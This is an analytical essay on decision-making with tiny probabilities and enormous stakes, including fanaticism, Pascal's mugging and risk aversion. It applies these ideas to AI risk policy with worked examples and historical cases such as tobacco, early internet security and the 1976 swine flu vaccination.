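Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, is not persuaded, because fanatics violate the principle that makes this seem absurd. The principle is that if you would judge one option no better than another whatever you learned, you should judge it no better now. Russell's counterexample uses the St Petersburg game, in which a coin is flipped until it lands heads. The prize is 2 if that takes one flip, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible length of game adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite.

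Suppose a fanatic can choose between two such games with lives as prizes, and every prize in the second game is one life larger. The second game is clearly better. But each of its prizes is finite, and the fanatic would rather play the first game than receive any finite prize. By the principle, the second game is therefore no better than the first.

Russell also shows that a weaker version of the principle, limited to a finite number of possible discoveries, supports fanaticism about either very good or very bad outcomes, given some other plausible assumptions. Russell does not know whether fanaticism is true, and thinks that every consistent view is strange.

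Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that we have to accept one of three problems for any type of good. We can be "reckless", their word for fanatical, or "timid", or we can give up transitivity. Timid people refuse, at some point, to accept a slightly lower chance of something vastly better. One cost of timidity is that distant events can change which choice is best. Suppose a timid person prefers a 99 percent chance of 1,000 happy lives to a 98 percent chance of any larger number, and has to choose between two projects that might bring happy lives into existence:

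| Number of happy lives | 98% chance | 1% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 1 trillion | 0 | 0 |
| Project B | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A distant galaxy, whatever we do | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Project A and the galaxy | 1 trillion + 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Project B and the galaxy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Project A is obviously better than project B. But once we count the galaxy, project B has a 99 percent chance of 1,000 lives and project A has a 98 percent chance of about a trillion, so the timid person has to choose B. Russell accepts that this is bizarre but points out that fanatics have a similar problem. If only the number of happy lives matters and the possible prizes have no upper limit, a rule that distant events never affect our choices contradicts other basic principles.

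### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake, and maximise expected value over the remaining possibilities. His reason is that we live only once. Someone who keeps paying for long shots will probably end up poor, because a lifetime is too short for a rare win to make up for the losses. Wilkinson replies that this reasoning suits decisions about one's own life better than moral decisions, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people.

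Monton would pay 50 dollars to play the St Petersburg game, according to WIT. Each possible length of game adds 1 dollar to the expected value, so he is in effect ignoring every game that lasts more than 50 flips, which means he ignores probabilities below about 5 in 10 quadrillion. That threshold excludes the research into exotic matter, but not a mugger whose promise you give a 1 in a trillion chance.

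The main difficulty is that the answer depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Suppose there is a 1 in a million chance that an asteroid will destroy a city. If we list a trillion combinations of where and when it might land, each has a probability of 1 in a million trillion, far below Monton's threshold. If we ignore each of them, we ignore the asteroid, although the danger is the same. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who exclude improbable possibilities become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one.

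A better version of the rule ignores the best and worst outcomes of each option up to a fixed total probability, such as 0.01 percent at each end. The result then doesn't depend on how finely we divide the outcomes. But Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, observes that this version still gives full weight to tiny changes in moderate probabilities. If the risk of extinction is 50 percent and a project would lower it by a trillionth of a percentage point, the reduction counts in full because both extinction and survival are too likely to ignore.

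A rule that always ignored such changes would be self-defeating. Suppose a woman would always give up a 1 in 1,000 chance of a much longer happy life for one extra guaranteed year. She starts with 1,001 guaranteed years, and someone offers her 1,000 trades based on a lottery with 1,000 equally likely results. Each trade adds one year under every result but takes away 1,001 years under one of them, a different one each time. She accepts every trade and ends up with 1,000 guaranteed years, one fewer than she started with.

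Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should not adopt a rule that always rejects long shots. They can instead have no settled preference about some long shots, as long as their choices remain consistent with one another. This allows a foundation to turn down a long shot without giving it a reason to do so.

### A ceiling on value

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to put a ceiling on how much any outcome can be worth. For example, we might value a world with n happy lives at:

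value = n ÷ (n + 10 billion)

On one bounded scale of value, ten billion lives are worth 0.5, and no number of lives is worth as much as 1. In an otherwise empty world, one life is worth about one ten-billionth, so we would never give up a guaranteed life for a chance smaller than about 1 in 10 billion, however many lives we might gain.

Wilkinson objects that our choices then depend on events in ancient Egypt. Suppose 90 billion people lived before us and we count their lives too. One more life is now worth a hundredth of what it was in the empty world, but the distance to the ceiling has shrunk only to a tenth of what it was. A small chance of an enormous prize can therefore outweigh one certain life at any probability down to 1 in 100 billion. Whether we should take a 1 in 50 billion chance of that prize may depend on how many people lived thousands of years ago.

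Russell describes a version that avoids this by setting separate ceilings on the value of nearby and distant lives. But a distant galaxy can then contain so much value that no improvement there could make up for a large loss here.

Tarsney points out that a ceiling can also favour very small reductions in extinction risk. If humanity survives, the future may be so close to the ceiling that one more life adds almost nothing. Saving a life today then matters mainly if humanity goes extinct. If the risk of extinction is 1 percent, the saved life counts for only about a hundredth of what it would if extinction were nearly certain, so a reduction in risk a hundred times smaller is enough to outweigh saving that life.

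A ceiling fits more easily with the usual principles of rational choice than a threshold does, but its defenders still have to explain why saving someone's life should be worth less because many other people exist.

### Aversion to risk

A person can also be cautious without ignoring any possible outcome. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines a birdwatcher choosing between two nature reserves. At the first she is certain to see 49 new species, and at the second she has a 50 percent chance of seeing 100 and a 50 percent chance of seeing none. The second has the higher expected value, but choosing the first seems reasonable, even if every new species pleases her equally.

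Pettigrew uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that allows this choice. The theory replaces the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome with a smaller number, for example by raising it to the power 1.5. A 50 percent chance of seeing 100 species then gets a weight of about 35 percent, so the gamble is worth about 35 species. Pettigrew calls this moderate risk aversion.

We might expect this to make people less interested in the far future and nothing more. But Pettigrew finds that it can make hastening human extinction better than preventing it. The model has four possible futures, and its unit of value is a year of extremely happy human life. The last column gives the weights that follow from the power of 1.5:

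| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 3.2 in 100 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 15 in 100 million |

Someone who maximises expected value gives the long happy future 100 times as much weight as the miserable one, while the risk-averse person gives the miserable future nearly five times as much weight as the happy one. Suppose a donation would lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and raise the probabilities of the other three futures proportionally. By expected value, the donation is worth about a billion years of extremely happy life. By the risk-averse person's weighting, it does more harm than good, and a donation that brought about a peaceful end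 to humanity would be better than doing nothing.

Pettigrew does not endorse this conclusion, and expects many readers to treat it as a reason to reject the moral assumptions behind it. The result reverses if the happy future is more than about 2.5 times as good as the miserable one is bad. With a slightly higher power of 1.6, it holds even at a factor of 8. With risk aversion, the answer still depends on a tiny probability, which is now a 1 in 10 million chance of a terrible future.

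Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that nearly all risk-averse people would prefer to maximise expected value consistently if they considered a long series of decisions together. Suppose the birdwatcher could make 100 trips, each offering either 35 species for certain or an independent 50 percent chance of 100. The safe choice gives her 3,500 sightings in total. If she gambles every time, she gets about 5,000 on average, with only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting fewer than 3,500. The argument is strong when applied to charities that make many separate grants, but weaker when applied to reducing extinction risk, because humanity cannot average the result over 100 attempts.

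### Numbers too small for the evidence

The remaining proposal, from WIT, is that we may round a very small probability to zero if the evidence cannot distinguish it from zero. A weather forecaster, for example, may be able to distinguish a 10 percent chance of rain from 30 percent but not 11 percent from 12. Unlike Monton's fixed threshold, the cut-off here depends on how good the evidence is.

Monton uses a similar argument about the mugger. Suppose that if you keep your wallet, a second mugger might come along and offer twice as much. To maximise expected value, you would have to know whether the chance of this is above or below about 1 in 2 billion. Nobody has evidence that precise, and Monton thinks we should ignore all such possibilities.

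However, if evidence cannot distinguish a probability of 1 in a billion from zero, it gives us no more reason to use zero than 1 in a billion. WIT considers a missile that might stop an asteroid from destroying humanity, with a chance of success somewhere between zero and 1 in 900 million. Rounding down to zero seems reckless when the missile is cheap and everyone's life is at stake. WIT suggests choosing a higher figure within the range, because underestimating the chance could be much worse than overestimating it.

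That may be right for the missile, but it lets the size of the stakes influence which probability we use, and the mugger exploits this. Rounding down is easier to defend when an action could also backfire. If terrorists might steal the missile and use it to steer the asteroid towards Earth, we would have to compare two tiny probabilities that we can't estimate.

### Whether AI decisions fall in this range

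The agency with a billion dollars to spend does not have this problem, because its decision depends on whether its credence is above 10 percent. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent and the AI experts' 3 percent for extinction from AI by 2100 are also far above any threshold that Monton would use. But an individual donor's chance of preventing extinction is much smaller than society's:

| Who acts, and on what assumption | Chance of preventing extinction |
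|---|---|
| Society, if it removes a tenth of a 3 percent risk | 3 in 1,000 |
| A funder with 1 billion dollars, on Greaves and MacAskill's estimate | 1 in 100,000 |
| A donor with 1,000 dollars, on the same estimate | 1 in 100 billion |
| A donor with 1,000 dollars, on Tarsney's deliberately unfavourable figure | 1 in 50 quadrillion |

The donors' figures assume that each dollar does the same amount of good. Only the probability in the last row falls below Monton's threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, but a donor with a higher threshold, such as 1 in a billion, would also ignore the third row.

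Chappell, whose example WIT discusses, shows what can go wrong if every donor ignores very small probabilities. Suppose a billion people could each fire a missile at an approaching asteroid, and each missile has an independent 1 in a billion chance of deflecting it. If everyone ignores chances below 1 in 100 million, nobody fires, even though humanity would have about a 63 percent chance of survival if everyone did.

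Pascal's mugging is different, because the mugger is no more likely to be telling the truth if a million people hand over their wallets than if one does. Donations to AI safety are partly like the missiles, since more researchers can try more approaches, and partly like the wallets, since all the donations fail together if the danger was never real or if nobody could have prevented it.

Yudkowsky strongly rejects justifying work on existential risk by multiplying a tiny probability by a large impact. If one danger has only a tiny chance of deciding humanity's fate, he argues, there should be a more likely danger to work on instead, and he considers AI one of the more likely ones. An extra dollar still changes the outcome very little, but that is true of any large project. In his view, the reasoning resembles Pascal's wager only if the whole effort has a tiny chance of success.

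This is a good answer to people who dismiss all work on AI risk as a Pascal's mugging. But a donor choosing between AI safety and mosquito nets controls only one contribution, and still has to estimate what it will add. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes a similar point about seatbelts, which Greaves and MacAskill had used to show that acting on small probabilities can be sensible. Wearing a seatbelt is sensible because it reduces the overall risk of dying on the road, but it doesn't follow that we should make any sacrifice for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large benefit.

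Yudkowsky's answer also depends on the whole effort having a serious chance of success, and several uncertainties together can make that chance small. Suppose AI has a 3 percent chance of causing extinction, safety research has a 10 percent chance of addressing the right problem, and if it does, a society-wide effort would halve the risk. The effort would then have a 0.15 percent chance of preventing extinction, or about 1 in 670. With 8 billion people alive, it would save 12 million lives in expectation, which someone can value highly without accepting fanaticism.

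The chance is much lower if the argument depends on a vast future. Suppose we give a probability of 1 in 10,000 that all the claims needed for an extremely long and safe future are true. The effort's chance of securing such a future is then about 1 in 7 million. If we also give only a 1 percent chance that such a future would contain as many people as the largest estimates assume, the chance of securing one that large is about 1 in 700 million, even for society as a whole. Someone who refuses to act on probabilities that small can still support the effort for the sake of people alive today.

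## What false alarms and missed warnings cost in policy

The version of the asymmetry argument that counts only people alive today comes down to one rule:

act if (probability that the warning is true) × (loss the measure would avoid) > cost of the measure

Acting makes sense when the agency's credence is above a threshold, which is the cost of acting divided by the loss it would avoid. The agency's threshold is 10 percent. Its credence would be 30 percent if its three signs are independent but 9.5 percent if they come from one source, so whether it should spend the billion depends on which is true.

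### How much evidence the threshold requires

A false alarm costs the agency 1 billion dollars. A missed warning costs it 9 billion, because it loses the 10 billion it could have saved but keeps the billion it didn't spend. The agency should therefore act when the odds that the warning is true are better than 1 to 9. Before the signs appeared, its odds were 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio it needs is the first figure divided by the second:

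(1 ÷ 9) ÷ (1 ÷ 19) ≈ 2.1

One sign with a likelihood ratio of 2 falls just short of justifying action, and two independent signs are more than enough. Weak evidence can justify action here only because the agency started so close to its threshold. With a prior of 0.1 percent, it would need a ratio of 111, or seven independent signs of that strength. With a prior of 15 percent, it should have acted before any sign appeared. People who say that faint evidence is enough are therefore also making an implicit claim about the prior.

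A government that follows this rule will act on many false alarms. Suppose it faces ten unrelated warnings, each with the agency's costs and a 20 percent chance of being true. If it acts on all ten, it will spend 10 billion dollars and save 20 billion on average, but about eight of the ten measures will turn out to be unnecessary. Voters may stop trusting a government with that record, and the rule doesn't account for that loss of trust unless someone adds it to the cost.

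### Preparing for an early arrival

In their RAND study, Sarma and colleagues set out the case for and against planning as if transformative AI will arrive early. If it arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, regulators may improvise, and the United States may fall behind countries with more coherent strategies. If it arrives in 2050, the government will have paid too early for testing facilities, technical staff and monitoring, though these are useful anyway.

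One argument against acting on weak evidence is that money spent on a speculative danger cannot go to present problems. Badly designed rules can also favour large companies that can afford to comply, discourage developers from releasing their models openly, and prevent people from using AI for defence. Some researchers will abandon projects because of the rules, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. Sarma and colleagues note that these harms are easy to underrate because they are spread out and delayed, whereas a disaster is vivid and people know whom to blame.

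The two cases are largely about different measures. The figures below are invented, apart from the agency's own:

| Measure | Cost | Loss avoided if the warning is true | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duty to report dangerous capabilities | $50 million | $5 billion | 1% |
| The agency's backup systems and staff | $1 billion | $10 billion | 10% |
| Licences that delay new AI products | $30 billion | $60 billion | 50% |

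A government should adopt the first two measures but not the licences at a credence of 30 percent, and only the reporting duty at 9.5 percent. Most of the early investments in RAND's case for preparing resemble the top row, and most of the harms in its case against come from rules like those in the bottom row. The costs in the bottom row are also the hardest to estimate. The threshold for the licences is 25 percent if they cost 15 billion dollars and 75 percent if they cost 45 billion, so the choice may depend on the value of research that never took place.

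Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that society should address more urgent harms from AI first because resources are limited. We can include this in the rule by measuring a project's cost by the best alternative use of the money. If the agency's billion could prevent 1.5 billion dollars of present harm, its threshold rises from 10 to 15 percent. It would then be wrong to act at 13 percent, the credence it reached when the signs partly overlapped. But the comparison depends on how much of the present harm the money would prevent, not only on how urgent that harm is.

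Sarma and colleagues also warn that the asymmetry argument can justify almost any level of spending, since people can defend each extra dollar by pointing to a possible catastrophe. This happens when they compare a small extra cost with the whole catastrophe instead of the part that the extra money would prevent. Suppose the agency's first billion dollars would reduce a trillion-dollar loss by 1 percent, and a second billion by only another 0.3 percent. The second billion would prevent 3 billion dollars of loss, so its threshold is about 33 percent. Even at a credence of 30 percent, the agency should stop after the first billion.

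RAND recommends favouring investments that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through some unexpected method, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems. Sarma and colleagues use the asymmetry argument themselves, saying that security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines because being unprepared for a dangerous capability would be substantially worse for a country than building testing facilities too soon. This is consistent with their warning, because testing facilities are cheap compared with the harm they might prevent. The argument gives much less support to the licences.

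### Whether governments should use AI risk probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the rule's first term. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they ask how a forecaster could justify a probability of human extinction from AI to someone who doubts it. Insurers can justify a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and using physics to calculate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

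That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

They also argue that a good record on other questions cannot show who is right about rare events. If one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1 percent, the second will rate a one-in-a-million danger as 10,000 times likelier than it is. Yet to tell the two apart confidently by their scores, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

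This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to act on tiny probabilities, but it matters less when the threshold for acting is high. The agency needs a credence above 10 percent, so a forecaster who reports 1 percent instead of one in a million won't change its decision. If a measure's threshold were 0.1 percent, the same forecaster's estimates would justify it against every danger, however remote. The objection is therefore much stronger against very cheap measures, and against the version of the asymmetry argument that relies on vast futures, than against the agency's plan.

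People whose estimates of the risk range from 0.25 to 12 percent should all support a measure with a threshold of 0.1 percent, but they will disagree about one with a threshold of 5 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want governments to choose policies that suit many different estimates of the risk and do some good even if it is negligible. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting on their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader added that a policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

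That reply seems right, because a government that does nothing behaves as if the probability were below the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the greater burden of proof. In their view, a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a good reason to treat a licence differently from a backup generator, which restricts nobody. But it does not settle every case, because if the state does not restrict a technology, people who reasonably believe it is dangerous may have to live with a risk they never accepted.

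### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, which means preparing before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) recommends protecting the free press and fair labour markets, building technical expertise in government, creating early warning systems, and giving whistleblowers legal protection. They call these "no regret" policies because the measures would help however AI develops.

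They also recommend, more cautiously, that governments promote competition and open releases of AI models, though they admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The recommendation is hard to reconcile with their principle that a policy should do no harm if its main assumptions are wrong, especially since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A resilience policy that includes open releases therefore depends on AI remaining a fairly ordinary technology.

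The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Kapoor and Narayanan's account of AI's economic effects but not their view of its dangers. He argues that AI is abnormal because even its developers do not know what risks will emerge, and that this could justify government action to stop companies from selling dangerous products. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that such restrictions would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by at most a few months, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. A longer delay would require governments to control which models companies may release and perhaps what researchers may publish.

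Their best historical example is encryption. The US government feared that criminals would use encryption to hide from the police, so it restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a way to read private messages, and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations removed most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The fear had some basis, but a government that considered only crime would have greatly underestimated the cost of the restrictions.

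A delay of a few months can still be worthwhile if people use it to repair vulnerable systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and that limiting access might help in the short run. They also acknowledge that the US government has a poor record on resilience, which weakens their case for it, since resilience requires Congress, many agencies and private organisations to work together. When we compare resilience with restriction, we should count the harm each would prevent if a real government carried it out. Resilience also helps most with harms from which society can recover, so it offers less protection against a permanent loss of control over AI.

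### How much proof to demand

Casper and colleagues liken calls for stronger evidence about AI to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. They describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" in which an industry pays for favourable research, publicises doubts and then argues that the science is too unsettled for action. They point out that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* did not disclose five of its seventeen authors' ties to for-profit companies. They also print statements about tobacco, climate change and AI side by side and invite readers to guess which is which.

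The guessing game is clever, but it is poor evidence that the AI warnings are true. An honest scientist facing a false alarm will ask for more evidence, and so will a company trying to hide a real danger. The request is about as likely in either case, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Undisclosed financial interests are a better reason for suspicion, although an argument can be correct even if the person making it stands to profit.

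Casper and colleagues are more persuasive when they distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because process rules produce the missing evidence. Their fifteen proposals include registering advanced models with the government, assessing their risks, protecting whistleblowers and reporting serious incidents.

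Without such duties, companies have reason not to create the evidence at all. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a possible design fault can later help a plaintiff. A firm that follows this advice will have fewer records of danger whether or not its products are dangerous, so the absence of such records should reassure us very little.

Casper and colleagues call the burden of some unnecessary registration paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the risks. That may be true for a large developer, but RAND's concern about small competitors applies to process rules too, particularly if a developer must pay outsiders to assess its models. Critics also fear that reporting duties will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based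 policy should work. That answer is reasonable, but policymakers can also misread information or use it selectively.

Companies could also overwhelm regulators with technical evidence that suits them, but they do not seem to dominate public comments by the volume of their citations. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed US regulations and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society organisations cited more research and legal sources. The study could not count evidence that companies did not disclose, and it did not test how much each comment influenced the final rules.

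California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024, arguing that regulation should rest on empirical evidence and science. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), argues that governments can use historical comparisons, simulations and tests that try to make a system fail as evidence, as well as harms people have already observed. For example, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause enormous harm without seeing one explode.

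But we can make that prediction because we understand the physics. The report's example of successful modelling, oil company research that predicted global warming fairly accurately, also relied on physics. We have no theory of similar quality for simulating how an AI system might behave in an unfamiliar situation. Such simulations are still evidence, but their likelihood ratios should usually be much closer to 1.

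The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Rishi Bommasani was the first author of the article that Casper and colleagues criticised, and a lead writer of the California report, which favours public disclosure, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harm. All of these resemble items on Casper and colleagues' list. The remaining dispute is mostly about measures with large and uncertain costs.

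### Tobacco and early internet security

Tobacco is the usual example of a missed warning. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and Bommasani and colleagues cite a 1954 American Cancer Society study that found a 52 percent higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger, but in 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. Two years later the government required its first warning on cigarette packs, with wording only that smoking "may be hazardous". Companies had lobbied against stronger wording and a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones.

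In 1998 the four largest tobacco companies settled lawsuits with 52 states and territories. Estimates of what they had to pay over the first 25 years range from $200 billion to $240 billion. This is the clearest figure for the cost of the missed warning, but it measures what the companies paid for past harm, not how many people would have lived longer if the government had acted in 1954.

Tobacco is also a poor test of whether to act on weak evidence, because the evidence was strong by 1964 at the latest and the government still chose a weak measure. The early internet is a closer parallel. A 1976 article described 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of 544,000 dollars, and warned that the complexity of operating systems made them very hard to secure. At the time, only a small, trusted community used the network. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that was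 meant to count connected machines but spread out of control, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10 percent of them.

Policymakers mostly responded to individual incidents, and the insecure design remained as the internet became a commercial network. Bommasani and colleagues put the resulting cost to the United States at millions of dollars a year, but also estimate consumers' losses at 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP, which would be about $270 billion to $1.2 trillion in a $30 trillion economy. Even with the right figure, we would still need to work out how much of the loss a safer design would have prevented, and whether stricter rules would have slowed the internet's growth.

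### The 1976 swine flu vaccination

In January 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army training centre in New Jersey, fell ill with influenza, and one died after an overnight hike. In February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four soldiers, including the one who had died. Blood tests later showed that the virus had spread from person to person and infected more than 200 recruits, but investigators found no cases in the surrounding communities.

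*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), an official review of the episode, explains why this alarmed the experts. A similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and nobody under 50 was likely to have specific antibodies. Many specialists also expected a pandemic about once a decade. One of them argued in the *New York Times* that pandemics came every eleven years, based on only the two intervals between those of 1946, 1957 and 1968.

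Officials had little time because vaccine makers, who grew the virus in fertilised eggs, were about to slaughter the roosters they needed, which would have halted production for several months. In March a memo to the health secretary set out four options, from leaving the matter to the market to vaccinating the whole population. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) quotes the memo's case for mass vaccination, which comes close to stating the asymmetry argument: the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford accepted the recommendation.

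Vaccination began on 1 October, and more than 40 million people were vaccinated. The pandemic never came. In November doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, in vaccinated people, and officials stopped the programme on 16 December. By then there were reports of 532 cases and 32 deaths. The syndrome also occurs without vaccination, so the vaccine did not necessarily cause every case, but it appeared to have raised the risk.

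The programme's direct budget was 137 million dollars. Suppose officials had expected a pandemic to kill 50,000 Americans, a tenth of the toll in 1918, and expected the vaccine to save half of them. If we value each life at 1 million dollars, the avoided loss is 25 billion, and the programme was worth its budget if the chance of a pandemic was above about 0.55 percent. Adding 32 deaths at the same value raises that threshold to about 0.7 percent. By this calculation, a 1 percent chance of a pandemic was enough to justify the programme, even though the warning proved false.

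Neustadt and Fineberg are more critical. They fault specialists for overconfidence in theories based on "meagre evidence", and officials for deciding more than they had to and failing to prepare for a change of mind. The slaughter of the roosters forced a quick decision about making vaccine, but not about giving it to everyone. One member of the CDC's advisory committee had suggested stockpiling the vaccine, which would have kept it available without exposing 40 million people to its side effects.

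The effect on public trust is harder to measure. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* quotes a judgement that the episode caused "an enduring public backlash against flu vaccination". In 1978 Neustadt and Fineberg wrote that the effect on the general public seemed small and might have been positive, since millions of people had heard of flu vaccines for the first time. They admitted that nobody had good information about this. They also credited the programme with a better system for monitoring side effects.

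Sencer, the CDC director who recommended the programme, lost his job soon after it ended. He and Millar still maintain that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to do too little. But they also write that the decision to start vaccinating because of the Fort Dix outbreak deserves serious debate. That admission is more telling than their defence of the programme, because Sencer had an obvious interest in defending it.

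### Hindsight and the choice of cases

One outcome is weak evidence about whether a probability estimate was reasonable, though hindsight makes it easy to blame the officials who ignored the tobacco warning and those who believed the swine flu warning. If the chance of a swine flu pandemic was 10 percent, there was a 90 percent chance that none would come, compared with 99 percent if the chance was 1 percent. The likelihood ratio is about 0.9, so the absence of a pandemic hardly helps us choose between the two estimates. Neustadt and Fineberg's criticism is stronger than blame based on the outcome because most of it concerns how officials used the evidence they had in March 1976.

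The tobacco settlement was at least 400 times larger than the vaccination budget, which Sencer and Millar put at less than $500 million in 2005 dollars. This ratio doesn't show that governments should act on almost any warning, because the settlement covers decades of harm, much of which an earlier warning label would not have prevented, and the vaccination budget leaves out the injuries and any loss of trust. We could also have got a very different ratio by comparing a minor missed warning with an expensive false alarm.

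The larger problem is how writers choose their cases. Historians who start with a disaster can usually find someone who predicted it, but this doesn't show how often warnings are right. If nine of ten disasters had an early warning, but people issued 300 equally credible warnings over the same period, only 3 percent of the warnings came true. The California report's studies of tobacco, energy and the internet share this weakness with Casper and colleagues' examples. Bommasani and colleagues also caution that no two cases are entirely parallel and that AI companies may not have the same motives as tobacco companies. To estimate how often a government should expect a false alarm, we would need a list of warnings drawn up before anyone knew which would come true.

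Even a complete list of past false alarms and missed warnings might not tell us much about AI. Tobacco researchers could count deaths among smokers, and flu specialists could study several earlier pandemics. Officials who respond to signs of transformative AI have no such record, so they have less reason than officials had in the 1976 swine flu scare to be confident that a warning is right or wrong.

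## Acting now, waiting, or setting triggers in advance

In 1976 the US government could have stockpiled its swine flu vaccine and given it to people only if the virus spread beyond Fort Dix. The agency in our example has so far had to choose between spending a billion dollars and doing nothing, but it could similarly wait a year and decide when it knows more.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out why such a delay can be valuable. They studied choices that nobody can undo, such as clearing an ancient forest for timber. A government that keeps the forest can still clear it next year. If it expects to learn more about what the forest is worth, keeping it has an extra benefit called option value, which is the expected gain from deciding later with better information. Arrow and Fisher showed that option value matters even to someone who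 is indifferent to risk. Henry showed that planners who replace an uncertain benefit with its average will make irreversible choices too often.

With AI, option value can favour either acting early or waiting. Nobody can undo a catastrophe, which is a reason to act early, but the agency can't get its billion dollars back either, which is a reason to wait. People who say we should keep our options open therefore have to explain which options we would lose by acting and which by waiting.

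### What a year's wait is worth

Suppose the agency sees a 30 percent chance that transformative AI arrives in time. Its preparations cost 1 billion dollars and save 10 billion if that happens, so acting now has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 billion dollars.

Suppose that if the agency waits a year, news will move its credence to either 54 percent or 6 percent, with equal chances. (The average has to be its current 30 percent, because an agency that expected its credence to rise should raise it already.) At 54 percent, the preparations are worth 4.4 billion. At 6 percent they would lose 0.4 billion, so the agency doesn't make them. Waiting is therefore worth half of 4.4 billion, or 2.2 billion. This is 0.2 billion more than acting now, and the difference comes entirely from the chance to avoid a bad investment.

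That calculation assumes that the preparations work just as well a year later. If the delay removes a fraction d of their effect, waiting is worth:

0.5 × (5.4 × (1 − d) − 1) billion dollars

Waiting is worth less than 2.0 billion when d is more than about 7 percent, and the agency's d is probably higher than that. If transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next five years, a fifth of the danger falls in the year the agency spends waiting, and waiting is worth only about 1.7 billion.

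The agency may be able to do better by splitting the programme. Suppose it spends 100 million dollars now on designs, contracts and a small trained staff, and this lets it complete the rest in time if the news is bad. It then pays the other 900 million only if its credence rises to 54 percent:

| Choice at a credence of 30 percent | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Spend the full billion now | $2.0 billion |
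| Wait a year, if the delay does no harm | $2.2 billion |
| Wait a year, if the delay removes a fifth of the effect | $1.7 billion |
| Spend $100 million now and decide on the rest in a year | $2.15 billion |

Waiting a year for news is worthwhile only if the news could change the decision. If the agency's credence could move only to 40 or 20 percent, it would make the preparations in either case, so waiting would gain nothing even if the delay did no harm. For the credence to fall to 6 percent, the agency would have to look for and not find a sign that appears 90 percent of the time when transformative AI is near and about a third of the time when it isn't. Few of the signs in earlier sections are that informative.

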